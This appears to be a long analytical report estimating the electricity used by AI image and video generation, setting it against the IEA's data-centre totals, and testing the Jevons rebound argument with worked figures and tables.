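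The next table uses the counts above instead. The energy per item comes from the ranges for images and five-second clips, which include energy used by the server and the building but not by training.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images a day | 0.7 billion | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Energy per image | 0.5 Wh | 1.5 Wh | 4 Wh |
| **Images, per year** | 0.13 TWh | 0.55 TWh | 2.9 TWh |
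| Clips a day | 10 million | 40 million | 200 million |
| Energy per clip | 5 Wh | 100 Wh | 700 Wh |
| **Clips, per year** | 0.02 TWh | 1.5 TWh | 51 TWh |
| **Total** | 0.15 TWh | 2.0 TWh | 54 TWh |
| Share of 485 TWh | 0.03% | 0.4% | 11% |

The middle total is about as much electricity as 200,000 American households use in a year. Adding training at 0.1 to 1.0 times the running energy, the Carbon Trust's range for video, would raise it to between 2.2 and 4 TWh. The shares are slightly too high because they compare counts mostly from 2026 with data centres' electricity use in 2025, which has since risen.

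The high case is not believable as it stands because the clips would cost too much to make. An H100, with its share of the server and building, uses about 0.9 to 1.4 kWh an hour, so a 700 Wh clip takes 30 to 46 minutes of chip time. At the rental price of $2 an hour, that is $1.00 to $1.54 a clip, and 200 million clips a day would cost $73 billion to $112 billion a year. Kling, one of the largest services, earns about half a billion dollars a year. Google pays less than the rental price for its own chips, but even half the cost would be too high to make the case believable.

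The number of clips and the energy per clip are linked. A company can give away hundreds of millions of clips only if each one is cheap to make, and cheap clips use little chip time. The highest estimate of one therefore fits with a middle or low estimate of the other.

Kling's revenue can also be used to roughly check the 100 Wh in the middle case. Kling took in more than $20 million in December 2025, according to KrASIA, or 20 to 25 cents per clip at the rates above. If Kuaishou had spent all of that on H100s at $2 an hour, each clip would have had six to seven and a half minutes of chip time and used about 90 to 175 Wh. The true figure is probably lower, since the company has other costs to cover, unless it was running Kling at a loss. Coignion and colleagues use a lower 2026 average of 24 Wh at the chip, or 31 to 48 Wh including the server and building. At that rate, 40 million clips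 a day would use 0.5 to 0.7 TWh a year, about the same as the images.

### Which unknown matters most

Changing one number at a time, and keeping the others at their middle values, shows where better data would help.

| Unknown | Range tried | Total at the low end | Total at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images a day | 0.7 to 2 billion | 1.8 TWh | 2.6 TWh |
| Energy per image | 0.5 to 4 Wh | 1.6 TWh | 2.9 TWh |
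| Clips a day | 10 to 200 million | 0.9 TWh | 7.9 TWh |
| Energy per clip | 5 to 700 Wh | 0.6 TWh | 10.8 TWh |

The estimated total depends most on the energy used per clip, then on the number of clips. The number of images is the best documented of the four quantities but has little effect on the total, so exact daily image counts from OpenAI and Google would barely reduce the uncertainty.

The top right-hand figures, 8 and 11 TWh, are also a more sensible upper limit than 54 TWh, because they require one extreme assumption instead of four. Either would cost between $10 billion and $23 billion a year at rental prices, which is a lot for a mostly free product, but the largest technology companies could afford it. At about 10 TWh, images and clips together would use roughly 2 per cent of data-centre electricity.

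All the clips in the estimate are five seconds long, so a shift to longer or higher-resolution clips could still push the total above this limit.

### If every viewer gets a new clip

So far the estimate has counted clips that people ask for. Most people watch far more video than they make, and one clip can serve any number of viewers. For five-second clips, an hour of viewing takes 720 of them, so

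energy per hour watched = 720 × energy per clip ÷ views per clip

Generating Coca-Cola's one-minute holiday advertisement used 6.3 MWh, by the lower estimate. If a hypothetical 100 million people each watched it once, generation would add 0.06 Wh per viewing, or about 4 Wh per hour watched, compared with 100 Wh per hour for a 100-watt television. An ordinary five-second clip that takes 100 Wh to generate, with no discarded attempts, would need 720 views before its generation energy per view fell to the television's level.

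The total is very different if each clip is watched only once. That would happen if a feed generated videos for each person scrolling through it, or if a game or virtual companion generated video in real time in response to the viewer. The table shows the energy per hour watched for four kinds of clip, and the total if 100 million people each watched for ten minutes a day, which is 12 billion clips a day.

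| Five-second clip | Energy per clip | Per hour watched | 100 million people, 10 minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Wan model with TurboDiffusion, 480p (graphics card only) | 0.3 Wh | 0.2 kWh | 1.3 TWh a year |
| Large Wan model with TurboDiffusion, 720p (graphics card only) | 3.8 Wh | 2.8 kWh | 17 TWh a year |
| Heavily optimised commercial clip, 720p | 50 Wh | 36 kWh | 220 TWh a year |
| Middle estimate above | 100 Wh | 72 kWh | 440 TWh a year |

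The scenario in the bottom row would use nearly as much electricity as all the world's data centres used in 2025, for an audience a tenth the size of the Gemini app's. Generating an hour of its video would use more than twice as much electricity as an American household uses in a day.

Cost also rules that row out. At 100 Wh per clip, each viewer would need 50 to 80 H100s running at full load for as long as they watched. Renting them would cost $100 to $160 an hour, far more than advertising pays. If a company launches a feed of this kind, it will have to use models like those in the top two rows, which are roughly what researchers can already run on a home graphics card.

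The small model in the top row generates video faster than a person can watch it, taking 1.9 seconds to make five seconds of video. It uses about twice as much electricity as the television. If 100 million people watched for ten minutes a day, the total would be smaller than the middle estimate for all the images and clips that people make now. But viewing time could grow a lot. A billion people watching for an hour a day would use about 80 TWh a year with the small model and about 1,000 TWh with the large model at 720p, which is twice what all data centres used in 2025.

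Those totals cover only the graphics card, at 16 frames a second and without sound. In a data centre, the rest of the server and the cooling would add 30 to 100 per cent. A service that responds in real time also can't queue its requests, so it would have to keep enough chips ready for the evening peak and leave some idle overnight. If the work ran on the viewer's device, the total would no longer include those idle chips, and the electricity would be used at home instead of in a data centre.

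A feed could also fall between the two extremes, with a company generating one version of a video for each of a few thousand types of viewer. If a 100 Wh clip got 1,000 views, the energy per hour watched would drop from 72 kWh to 72 Wh, less than the television uses. The total would then depend as much on how finely the company divides its audience as on how efficient its model is.

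## How much of the growth in data-centre electricity comes from generative AI?

AI-focused data centres accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in data-centre electricity use in 2025. Generative AI, which produces text, code, images or video, probably accounted for between a third and three-quarters of the growth, but no company publishes the figures that would narrow the range. Image and video generation probably accounted for about 3 per cent of the growth.

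The three-quarters figure comes from a top-down estimate, which starts with all the electricity the machines use and divides it among the kinds of work they do. The total includes uses that nobody counts, such as failed experiments and idle servers. Dividing it is the hard part, because a chip choosing advertisements can draw the same power as one making a video clip.

### The rise in 2025

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 416 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, a rise of 69 TWh, or 17 per cent. These totals cover servers, cooling, lighting and everything else needed to run the building. According to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?*, they leave out cryptocurrency mining and the phones and laptops people use to reach AI tools.

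For AI-focused data centres, the IEA gives growth of 50 per cent in 2025 and a projected level of about 465 TWh in 2030. The missing number is the level in 2025, which Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, a summary of the IEA's data, puts at 155 TWh. The level in 2024 was therefore about 155 ÷ 1.5 = 103 TWh, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2030, projected | Share of 2025 rise | Share of rise, 2025 to 2030 |
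|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | 103 TWh | 155 TWh | 465 TWh | 75% | 67% |
| All other data centres | 313 TWh | 330 TWh | 480 TWh | 25% | 33% |
| Total | 416 TWh | 485 TWh | 945 TWh | | |

Rounding makes little difference. If the 50 per cent figure were 45 or 55 per cent, the AI-focused share of the 2025 rise would be 70 or 80 per cent. Electricity use at other data centres grew by only about 5 per cent.

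World electricity demand rose by around 800 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, so data centres accounted for about 9 per cent of the increase and AI-focused ones for 6 or 7 per cent. The share was much larger in the United States, where data-centre use rose by 41 TWh. Data centres accounted for around half of the growth in American electricity demand, according to Razzouk (2026), *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*.

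### How the IEA gets its totals

Nobody meters all the world's data centres. The IEA instead builds its total from shipments of servers, using a method that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an American government research centre, developed over two decades:

1. Market research firms supply the number of servers shipped each year, and the IEA uses an assumed lifetime to work out how many are still running.
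2. It estimates each server's average power as P(idle) + u × (P(max) − P(idle)). P(idle) is the power the server draws when it has no useful work, P(max) is the most it draws in operation, and u is its utilisation rate.
3. It adds storage drives and the network equipment inside the building.
4. It multiplies the result by the PUE for that region and type of site. In 2025 the average was 1.13 for the giant "hyperscale" sites of the largest technology companies, and 1.89 for data centres that businesses run for themselves.

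A hypothetical AI server that draws 2 kW when idle and 10 kW at most would average 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8 kW at 60 per cent utilisation. Over a year it would use about 60 MWh, or 67 MWh with a PUE of 1.13. At 80 per cent utilisation, it would use 24 per cent more.

Utilisation is hard to observe from outside a data centre. The IEA takes its utilisation rates, idle power and server lifetimes from Berkeley Lab's estimates for the United States and applies them worldwide, including to China, where data centres used 117 TWh in 2025. So Berkeley Lab's own total for the United States is not an independent check on the IEA's.

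The IEA estimates that the world's data centres had 114 GW of installed capacity in 2025 and ran at an average load of 48 per cent. Each percentage point of load is worth about 10 TWh a year, so an error of five points would shift the total by 50 TWh, about as much as the whole rise at AI-focused sites. If the error stayed the same from year to year, the growth rate would barely change. But if AI servers became much busier in 2025 as the number of users tripled, and the assumed load wasn't raised enough to match, the estimated growth would be too low.

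### Other ways to check the growth

Company reports cover part of the total. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together used about 110 TWh in 2024, up 20 per cent in a year and just over a quarter of the IEA's figure for all data centres. The IEA derived Amazon's figure from its water consumption, so some of this evidence is indirect. The companies had not yet reported on 2025 when the IEA published its estimates.

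The IEA also uses satellites to track 21 very large AI sites in the United States. It estimates that their capacity tripled in 18 months to more than 6 GW, an increase of roughly 4 GW. At half load, the added capacity would use about 18 TWh a year, a third of the estimated rise of about 52 TWh at AI-focused data centres worldwide. This makes the worldwide estimate look plausible, although the periods don't match exactly and the IEA infers capacity from floor space.

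Counting planned projects gives much larger numbers, but these are a poor guide to actual growth. By January 2026 large electricity users in Texas, mainly data centres, had asked to connect more than 230 GW to the state's grid, whose record peak demand is 85 GW. The requested capacity is twice that of all the data centres in the world. Developers can apply to connect more sites than they intend to build, and the IEA expects only a limited share of the requests to go ahead.

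Chip supply sets a firmer limit. Analysts estimate that factories can make enough high-speed memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. The IEA's central projection requires about 20 GW a year by 2030. At a 48 per cent load, 20 GW of new servers would use about 84 TWh a year before cooling. In the projection, electricity use by AI-focused data centres grows by an average of 62 TWh a year, so the shipments would be enough to supply that growth and replace some old servers.

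### How firm is the projection for 2030?

The IEA's central case for data-centre electricity use in 2030 is 945 TWh, often rounded to 950, and its other three cases range from 833 to 1,008 TWh. In November 2026 it repeated that demand could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Ritchie says the range is narrow because data centres take years to build, so companies have already committed to much of what will be running in 2030.

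The IEA's cases diverge by 2035, ranging from 942 to 1,637 TWh. The lowest figure is for the case with slow AI adoption, which levelled off at around 700 TWh in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, from April 2025. The IEA describes the case as largely unchanged since then, despite the higher figure.

Rapid growth in computing hasn't always had this effect. Between 2010 and 2018 the amount of computing in data centres rose by more than 550 per cent and their energy use by only 6 per cent, according to Ritchie, in *What’s the impact of artificial intelligence on energy demand?*

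### From "AI-focused" to "generative"

The 155 TWh for "AI-focused" data centres includes the ordinary servers and cooling equipment at those sites, but leaves out accelerators in other data centres. The IEA's 2025 projections avoid this problem by breaking the growth down by type of equipment. Between 2024 and 2030, accelerated servers (those with accelerators) are projected to account for almost half of the increase, conventional servers for about 20 per cent, storage and networking for about 10 per cent, and cooling and other infrastructure for about 20 per cent.

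If the remaining 30 per cent is divided between the two kinds of server in proportion to their growth, accelerated servers account for about 70 per cent of the increase. Counting by building gives a similar share, with AI-focused buildings contributing 67 per cent of the increase between 2025 and 2030.

Accelerators also run AI that generates nothing for a user to read or watch, which makes generative AI's share harder to estimate. Social media companies use such AI to decide which posts and advertisements to show and to find content that breaks their rules. Ritchie thinks diffuse use of AI across the internet is the most plausible explanation for most of its electricity use. Her examples also include generative uses, such as summaries in Google's search results and assistants in office software, so her explanation doesn't separate the two kinds.

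No company has published the split, so the table divides the 52 TWh rise at AI-focused data centres under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Rise due to generative AI | Share of the total 2025 rise |
|---|---|---|
| All the electricity at AI-focused sites goes to generative AI | 52 TWh | 75% |
| Half did in 2024, and the other half grew 5%, like ordinary data centres | 49 TWh | 71% |
| Half did in both years | 26 TWh | 37% |
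| A quarter did in 2024, and that quarter doubled in 2025 | 26 TWh | 37% |

The higher rows look more likely. The main AI model providers reported a tripling in users and a fivefold rise in revenue over the past year, and nothing suggests that feed ranking or advertising models grew nearly as fast. Growth in users and revenue doesn't convert directly into growth in electricity use, though, because the energy per task was falling. A share well below a third would require generative AI's electricity use to have started from a small base and grown slowly despite the new users.

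### Training, experiments and idle machines

Training and running generative models both use electricity, and only some of it produces anything a user sees. The IEA finds that the balance has already shifted decisively from training to running models, but gives no percentages. Meta allocated 30 per cent of its AI power capacity to experiments and training, which is one of the few published figures. If the whole industry were like Meta, about 46 of the 155 TWh would go to developing models. But Meta runs a large advertising business, and a company that mainly sells chatbots may divide its capacity differently.

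Ritchie gives training a smaller role because even some of the largest models reportedly take less than a terawatt-hour to train. Her example is xAI's Grok 4, at 0.31 TWh, which is 0.2 per cent of the electricity AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

But the figure covers only the final training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and models they never release. If ten developers each used ten times as much electricity on this work as xAI used on Grok 4's final run (both tens are invented), together they would use 31 TWh, a fifth of the total. So model development as a whole can take a large share of the electricity even if final runs take very little.

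Epoch AI also compares Grok 4's training to the annual energy use of a town of 4,000 Americans. Dividing 0.31 TWh by 4,000 gives 78 MWh per person, nearly eight times the electricity an average American household uses in a year, so the comparison must include petrol, heating and all other energy. The electricity used in training would have supplied about 31,000 households for a year.

Idle machines also use some of this electricity. The IEA's method includes the power that servers draw while waiting for work, but most measurements of a single query or clip don't. In Google's breakdown for text prompts, reserve machines used 10 per cent of the energy. If that share held everywhere, they would use about 11 of the 109 TWh left after Meta's allowance for development.

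### The missing 98 per cent

The IEA's report contains a short calculation, in a box titled "How much compute does AI actually need?", that has become the main argument for a large hidden use of AI. It goes:

10 billion queries a day × 1 Wh × 365 days ≈ 3.6 TWh a year

Ten billion queries is roughly the number of internet searches people make each day, and about four times the 2.5 billion daily prompts that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in mid-2025. The assumed 1 Wh per query is three to four times the published figures for a typical text query. Even so, the total is less than 1 per cent of the electricity data centres use. The IEA concludes that most of the capacity companies are planning must be for other work, such as training, image and video generation, agents or business uses that don't appear in public figures.

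Ritchie applies the same calculation to existing data centres. Text queries account for about 2 per cent of the 155 TWh used at AI-focused sites, which leaves some 151 TWh to explain. She calls this the "missing" energy puzzle.

The calculation is good evidence that ordinary chatbot questions are a small part of the total. Even if the 1 Wh figure were five times higher, they would account for only 12 per cent. The calculation is much weaker evidence about what makes up the remainder, which could come from several sources. The IEA also chose 1 Wh partly to allow for heavier requests, including some that involve images or video, so the 3.6 TWh and the remainder don't divide neatly into text and everything else.

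No company that has published its energy use per query has also published how it divides its capacity among these uses. The IEA wants companies to disclose this division, since planners would learn far more from it than from another figure for a single prompt.

### Could video fill the gap?

Video probably explains little of the growth, although it is often suspected because each request takes so much energy. To account for 151 TWh at 100 Wh per clip, people would have to generate about 4 billion clips a day, a hundred times the middle estimate of 40 million. Renting the chips to make that many clips would cost more than $200 billion a year, about 400 times Kling's revenue.

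A smaller share is easier to test, so the next table gives the number of items a day that would use 15.5 TWh a year, a tenth of the electricity that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. The energy per image and per clip comes from the middle estimates above. For agents, the figure is double the IEA's 50 Wh at the chip, following Ritchie, to cover the rest of the data centre.

| Use | Energy per item | Items a day needed | Known or estimated use |
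|---|---|---|---|
| Text queries | 1 Wh | 42 billion | 2.5 billion a day in ChatGPT, mid-2025 |
| Images | 1.5 Wh | 28 billion | about 1 billion a day |
| Five-second clips | 100 Wh | 420 million | about 40 million a day, a rough guess |
| Agent tasks with reasoning | 100 Wh | 420 million | no count |

Image generation would have to be 28 times as common to account for a tenth of the growth in data-centre electricity, so it can be ruled out as a major use. Video generation falls short of a tenth by a factor of ten. The estimated number of clips could be off by a factor of three and the energy per clip by several times, but video could reach a tenth only if both estimates were too low.

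Agents are a more likely explanation for the missing electricity. Ritchie imagines a heavy user who sets an agent four complex tasks an hour for six hours a day, which would use 2.4 kWh a day. Over a year, about 2.3 million such people would use 2 TWh, as much as the middle estimate for all the world's images and clips. Fifteen million would use 13 TWh. An agent can also keep working when nobody is waiting for it, so human attention doesn't limit its use as it limits the number of clips a person asks for.

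The agent figure is uncertain. The IEA derived it from one language model, assuming four to six successive calls per task, and treats it as an order-of-magnitude estimate. An agent renaming a few files will use far less than 100 Wh, and one doing a long programming job may use far more.

If images and clips had used nothing in 2024 and 2 TWh in 2025, they would account for 3 per cent of that year's 69 TWh rise. This overstates their share, because people were already making images and clips in 2024 and the counts behind the 2 TWh come mostly from 2026. Adding another 2 TWh for training the models would bring the share to 6 per cent. Even 10 TWh, near the top of the range that companies could afford, would be 14 per cent of the rise, and only if all of it had been added in a single year.

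### What scarce chips do to the sums

Generating an extra clip doesn't always add its full energy to the total. The memory shortage could last until at least late 2027, and until it ends companies can't just buy more servers whenever a tool becomes popular. If their chips are already busy, a surge in video generation displaces other work, and total electricity use hardly changes. OpenAI faced this trade-off with Sora, which was taking up computing power that the company could use elsewhere. If the chips are idle, the surge immediately raises electricity use by the difference between their idle and working power.

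The limit loosens over several years, because popular products give companies a reason to order more chips and build more data centres. A product's share of today's electricity can therefore understate or overstate its contribution to growth. Video could use a small share now and still lead a company to build a new site. It could also use a large share that would otherwise have gone to something else.

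The IEA's projection doesn't show how large video will become, because it starts from chip shipments and contains no separate forecast of clips. Coignion and colleagues expect the average clip in 2030 to take 214 Wh at the chip, or about 280 to 430 Wh including the server and building. At that rate, 300 to 460 million clips a day would use a tenth of the 465 TWh that the IEA projects for AI-focused data centres in 2030. That is seven to eleven times the middle estimate of today's number. If the energy per clip stayed at 100 Wh, reaching that share would take nearly 1.3 billion clips a day.

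## What does the rebound argument claim, and when does it hold?

When engineers cut the energy needed to make something, it usually gets cheaper, so people use more of it, which cancels part of the energy saving. Few economists dispute this. The stronger claim, what people usually mean by the Jevons paradox, is that demand grows so much that total energy use rises. Whether that happens with generated clips depends on how much of the cost saving reaches users and how strongly they respond to it.

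### Coal, iron and steam

The English economist William Stanley Jevons made the rebound argument in *The Coal Question* in 1865, when people feared that Britain would run out of cheap coal. He claimed that better engines and furnaces would increase coal use. He called the common view that they would make the coal last longer "wholly a confusion of ideas" and added, "The very contrary is the truth."

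Jevons started from the same identity, E = N × e, with an industry's coal use equal to the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. If ironmasters need less coal per ton of iron, their profits rise and attract new capital. The price of iron falls, customers buy more, and eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the improved ones save.

Jevons's best evidence was Scottish iron. Coal use per ton fell to less than a third of its former level while total coal use rose tenfold, so output must have risen about thirtyfold or more. Jevons attributed this growth to the saving in coal, but the writer he quotes on the iron trade put it down to cheaper smelting only "in some part". Jevons also describes the rapid progress of iron shipbuilding, and demand for those ships probably had other causes besides cheap iron.

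Greater efficiency can also create a use that barely existed before, as it did with steam engines. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it. In Jevons's words, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Over the following century, engineers made steam engines about ten times more efficient, and the engines spread to mines, waterworks and factories.

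People who cite Jevons rarely mention that he made an exception for coal burned at home, about a third of the total. He thought that if households burned less, most of the saved coal would stay in the ground for later generations. He doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that a family wants only so much heat, whereas an ironmaster with lower costs can sell to new customers. Someone generating a clip for a birthday greeting is more like the household, and an advertising agency is more like the ironworks.

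Jevons also accepted that extra coal use might not outweigh the saving within a single industry. In that case, he argued, progress in one industry would stimulate others and raise coal use indirectly. This makes his claim much harder to test, because the extra coal could be burned anywhere in the economy. John Maynard Keynes, writing in 1936, thought the argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

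### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

Economists measure rebound as a share of the expected saving:

rebound = energy saving lost to extra use ÷ energy saving expected

If a video tool uses 100 MWh a month, halving the energy per clip should save 50 MWh. If the number of clips then grows by half, 25 MWh of the saving is lost and the rebound is 50 per cent. If the number of clips triples, the total rises to 150 MWh and the rebound is 200 per cent. A rebound above 100 per cent is called backfire.

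Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, separate the effect into several types, of which three are economic:

- **Direct rebound** is extra use of the product that became more efficient. Clips get cheaper, so people make more clips.
- **Indirect rebound** is extra use of other things. A small business that spends less on clips might spend the difference on a delivery van.
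- **Economy-wide rebound** comes from changes in how the whole economy produces and consumes, as when cheap steam power made new industries possible.

Only direct rebound counts towards the total electricity used for AI images and clips. The total for data centres also depends on what companies do with the chip time they free. If a company halves the chip time per clip while chips are scarce, it can use the spare time for chatbots or agents. The chips then stay busy and the data centre uses about as much electricity as before, so the rebound is close to 100 per cent even if nobody makes more clips.

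The economy-wide version returned in the 1980s, when the economists Khazzoom and Brookes argued that better energy efficiency might raise energy use. Saunders (1992), in *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth*, named the idea after them and tested it against the standard theory of economic growth. In that theory, firms combine energy with labour, capital and materials. When energy efficiency improves, each unit of energy does more work, much as if energy had become cheaper. Whether firms then use more energy in total depends on how easily they can substitute it for the other inputs, as *The Energy Rebound Battle* in Issues in Science and Technology explains. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution.

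Saunders found that backfire can happen under "fairly reasonable conditions", but added that this does not prove the postulate. Energy efficiency can also raise energy use by speeding up economic growth. Saunders also found that gains in the efficiency of labour or capital raise energy use, so a rise in energy use after a wave of new technology may have little to do with energy efficiency.

Evidence about one product can't settle a claim of this kind. The UK Energy Research Centre's review of more than 500 studies and reports gave the postulate its own technical report, on energy, productivity and growth. But substitution matters for clips, because a video generator uses chips and electricity in place of camera crews, sets and editors. A fall in the price of generation could bring in a lot of new work where that swap is easy, as with the background of an advertisement, but the price hardly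 matters where the swap is hard, as with a live football match.

### The condition for backfire

Suppose engineers make a clip k times more efficient, so its energy falls from e to e/k. Suppose also that the company's costs fall in step and it passes on the whole saving, so the price falls from p to p/k. A common way to describe the response is

N ∝ p^(−η)

where N is the number of clips and η (the Greek letter eta) is the price elasticity, the percentage rise in use that follows a one per cent fall in price. When the price falls by a factor of k, the number of clips grows by a factor of k^η. Multiplying by the new energy per clip gives

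new total ÷ old total = k^η × (1/k) = k^(η − 1)

The total rises only if η is greater than 1. For a tenfold saving, k is 10:

| Elasticity η | Number of clips | Total energy | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.10 of the original | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 | 24% |
| 1 | 10 times | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times | 1.26 | 129% |
| 2 | 100 times | 10 | 1,100% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, extra use cancels only about a quarter of the saving from a change this large, not half. Larger efficiency gains widen the difference between low and high elasticity. With a hundredfold saving, which researchers have roughly reached with open video models, an elasticity of 0.5 cuts total energy use to a tenth and an elasticity of 2 multiplies it by 100.

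The formula treats η as a constant, which is convenient but probably wrong, and Savery's engine is a good reason to doubt it. At 100 Wh a clip, a feed that generated new video for every viewer would cost over $100 per viewer-hour, so a 20 per cent price cut would attract almost nobody. At a hundredth of the cost, the same feed might be viable as a business. Use could therefore respond weakly to price cuts for years and then jump, and an elasticity measured in one price range may not apply in another.

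### How much of the cost falls?

The derivation also assumes that the cost of a clip falls as fast as its energy, which depends on what the engineers changed.

Suppose only the electricity used per clip changes, for example through better cooling, and electricity makes up a tenth of the cost. If the electricity per clip falls tenfold, the price falls from 1 to 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91, a drop of 9 per cent. Even users with an elasticity of 2 would then make only 21 per cent more clips. Total electricity use would fall to 12 per cent of its old level, so nearly all the saving would remain.

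A tenth is probably a high estimate of electricity's share of the cost. At 8 cents per kWh, an H100 and its share of the server and building use 7 to 11 cents' worth of electricity an hour, which is 4 to 6 per cent of a $2 hourly rent. Electricity would be a larger share for a company that owns its chips and doesn't pay a rental firm's profit. If the chips cost $1 an hour to own and run, it would be 7 to 11 per cent.

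Using fewer denoising steps has a very different effect, because it saves chip time as well as electricity. When Munir and colleagues used a smaller model for some of the steps, chip time and energy both fell by 49 per cent. Chip time makes up most of the cost of a clip, so the saving applies to most of the cost. The next table compares the two cases using the simple formula, again for a tenfold saving. The middle row assumes that a tenth of the cost, such as staff, storage and safety checks, stays the same.

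| What falls tenfold | New price | Total energy, η = 0.5 | η = 1.1 | η = 2 | η needed for backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole cost | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.26 | 10 | above 1 |
| Chip time and electricity (90% of cost) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 2.8 | above 1.4 |
| Electricity only (10% of cost) | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | above 24 |

No plausible product has an elasticity of 24, so savings that affect only the electricity bill are unlikely to be cancelled out by increased use. The IEA calculates that moving from a data centre with a PUE of 1.6 to one with a PUE of 1.2 cuts total energy use by about a quarter. If electricity is a tenth of the cost, the price falls by 2.5 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, use would rise by 5 per cent and total energy would still fall by 21 per cent.

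Most of the large savings in video have come from software that shortens the chip's work. These savings belong in the middle row, so they are the ones that could backfire.

The rebound argument also requires prices to fall when costs do. A company may instead keep the savings as profit, or spend them on longer or sharper clips, which raises the energy used per clip again. Free users pay nothing, so their use is limited mostly by waiting time and effort, plus any cap the company sets.

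Faster software shortens the wait, which could encourage people to make more clips. Luccioni and colleagues cite research that found that road improvements led to more congestion, presumably because quicker journeys drew more drivers. But the wait is only part of the time a user spends on a clip. Suppose someone spends 30 seconds writing a request, 60 seconds waiting and 10 seconds watching. If faster software cuts both the wait and the energy per clip tenfold, the total time falls from 100 seconds to 46. If use responds to time with an elasticity of 1.1, the user makes 2.3 times as many clips and total energy still falls by three-quarters. A looser limit on free clips, which the company sets, could have a bigger effect than either the price or the wait.

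### Lighting, driving and computing

Writers on rebound often use lighting as an example. The Breakthrough Institute, an American research group that favours technological solutions to environmental problems, uses it in *Why Energy Efficiency May Not Decrease Energy Consumption* to question analyses by the IEA and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assumed that efficiency could cut global energy use by about 30 per cent.

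An LED bulb uses about 8 W to give as much light as an old 60 W bulb, so switching to LEDs would backfire, raising a household's lighting energy, only if the household used more than seven times as much light. That seems very unlikely in a home that is already bright, but quite possible in a village where people had been using candles, or for a company that can now afford a giant outdoor screen.

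Car travel has a similar limit. A motorist who covers 15,000 km a year at an average of 50 km an hour spends 300 hours driving. In a car that goes twice as far on a litre of fuel, the same motorist would have to drive more than 600 hours to burn more fuel than before. Fuel is also only part of the cost of driving, so the price per kilometre falls by much less than half. Total fuel use can still climb if more people buy cars or if carmakers put the better engines into heavier vehicles. But growth in car ownership that comes from rising incomes isn't rebound.

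The Breakthrough Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions About Energy Efficiency* blurs this distinction. It points out that car engines, computers and light bulbs used less energy in total when they were less efficient, and attributes the later growth to faster, cheaper services. Incomes and populations also rose over the same period, but the institute's comparison attributes all the growth to efficiency.

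Data centres offer the closest comparison with AI. From 2010 to 2018 their electricity use rose by only about 6 per cent, to roughly 205 TWh, while their computing grew 6.5-fold, so energy per unit of computing fell by a factor of 6.1. The electricity and computing figures come from a 2020 study by Masanet and colleagues, cited in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025).

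People often cite this period as proof that efficiency can hold energy use down, and it did. But the size of the rebound depends on how much computing would have grown without the efficiency gain. Nobody knows that figure, so the table uses three assumed values.

| Growth in computing that would have happened anyway | 2018 energy with no efficiency gain | 2018 energy with the gain but no extra use | Actual 2018 energy | Rebound |
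|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 193 TWh | 32 TWh | 205 TWh | 107% |
| Threefold | 580 TWh | 95 TWh | 205 TWh | 23% |
| All 6.5-fold | 1,260 TWh | 205 TWh | 205 TWh | 0% |

The same record can count as slight backfire or as no rebound at all. The top row is hard to believe because it assumes that, if computers hadn't improved, the world would have wanted no more computing in 2018 than in 2010, even though smartphones and video streaming were spreading through those years. The bottom row isn't believable either, because cheaper computing helped smartphones and streaming spread.

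The flat period ended at about the same time as those figures. Using IEA data, *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) reports that data-centre electricity use has grown by about 12 per cent a year since 2017, and attributes the growth to cloud computing, online media, social media and AI. Growth at that rate from 205 TWh in 2018 gives about 405 TWh in 2024, close to the IEA's figure of about 415 TWh. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (Sharma, 2024) reports a faster rise, 2.5-fold worldwide between 2016 and 2022 and 3.7-fold at Google.

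This change of direction doesn't fit a simple Jevons explanation well. If efficiency gains were the main cause of rising energy use, energy use should have climbed during the 2010s, when energy per unit of computing was falling by about a fifth every year. Some of those gains can't be repeated, because the largest data centres now have a PUE of about 1.1 and better cooling can save little more energy. If energy use rose after 2017 partly because efficiency improved more slowly, that part of the rise has the opposite cause to the one Jevons described.

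### Growth with other causes

AI use has at least as many reasons to grow, apart from efficiency, as data centre use did in the 2010s. Better picture quality and integration into popular apps would lead people to make more clips even if each one took as much energy as before.

Investment may matter more than either. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75 per cent in 2026. Companies are building ahead of demand, partly with borrowed money, because investors expect AI to earn large profits later. Once the chips are running, companies have a reason to keep them in use, which they can do by offering clips for free or below cost. OpenAI was reportedly losing up to $1 million a day on Sora. Subsidised prices encourage people to make more clips, as efficiency gains do, but the extra clips aren't rebound because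 no efficiency gain caused them.

Sharma tries to combine investment and efficiency in one model borrowed from thermodynamics. In this model, a cloud company uses electricity to earn revenue, uses the revenue to build more data centres, and so uses more electricity. The model predicts that a company's energy use will be proportional to all the revenue it has ever earned, and data from Meta and Google for 2016 to 2022 fit the prediction well.

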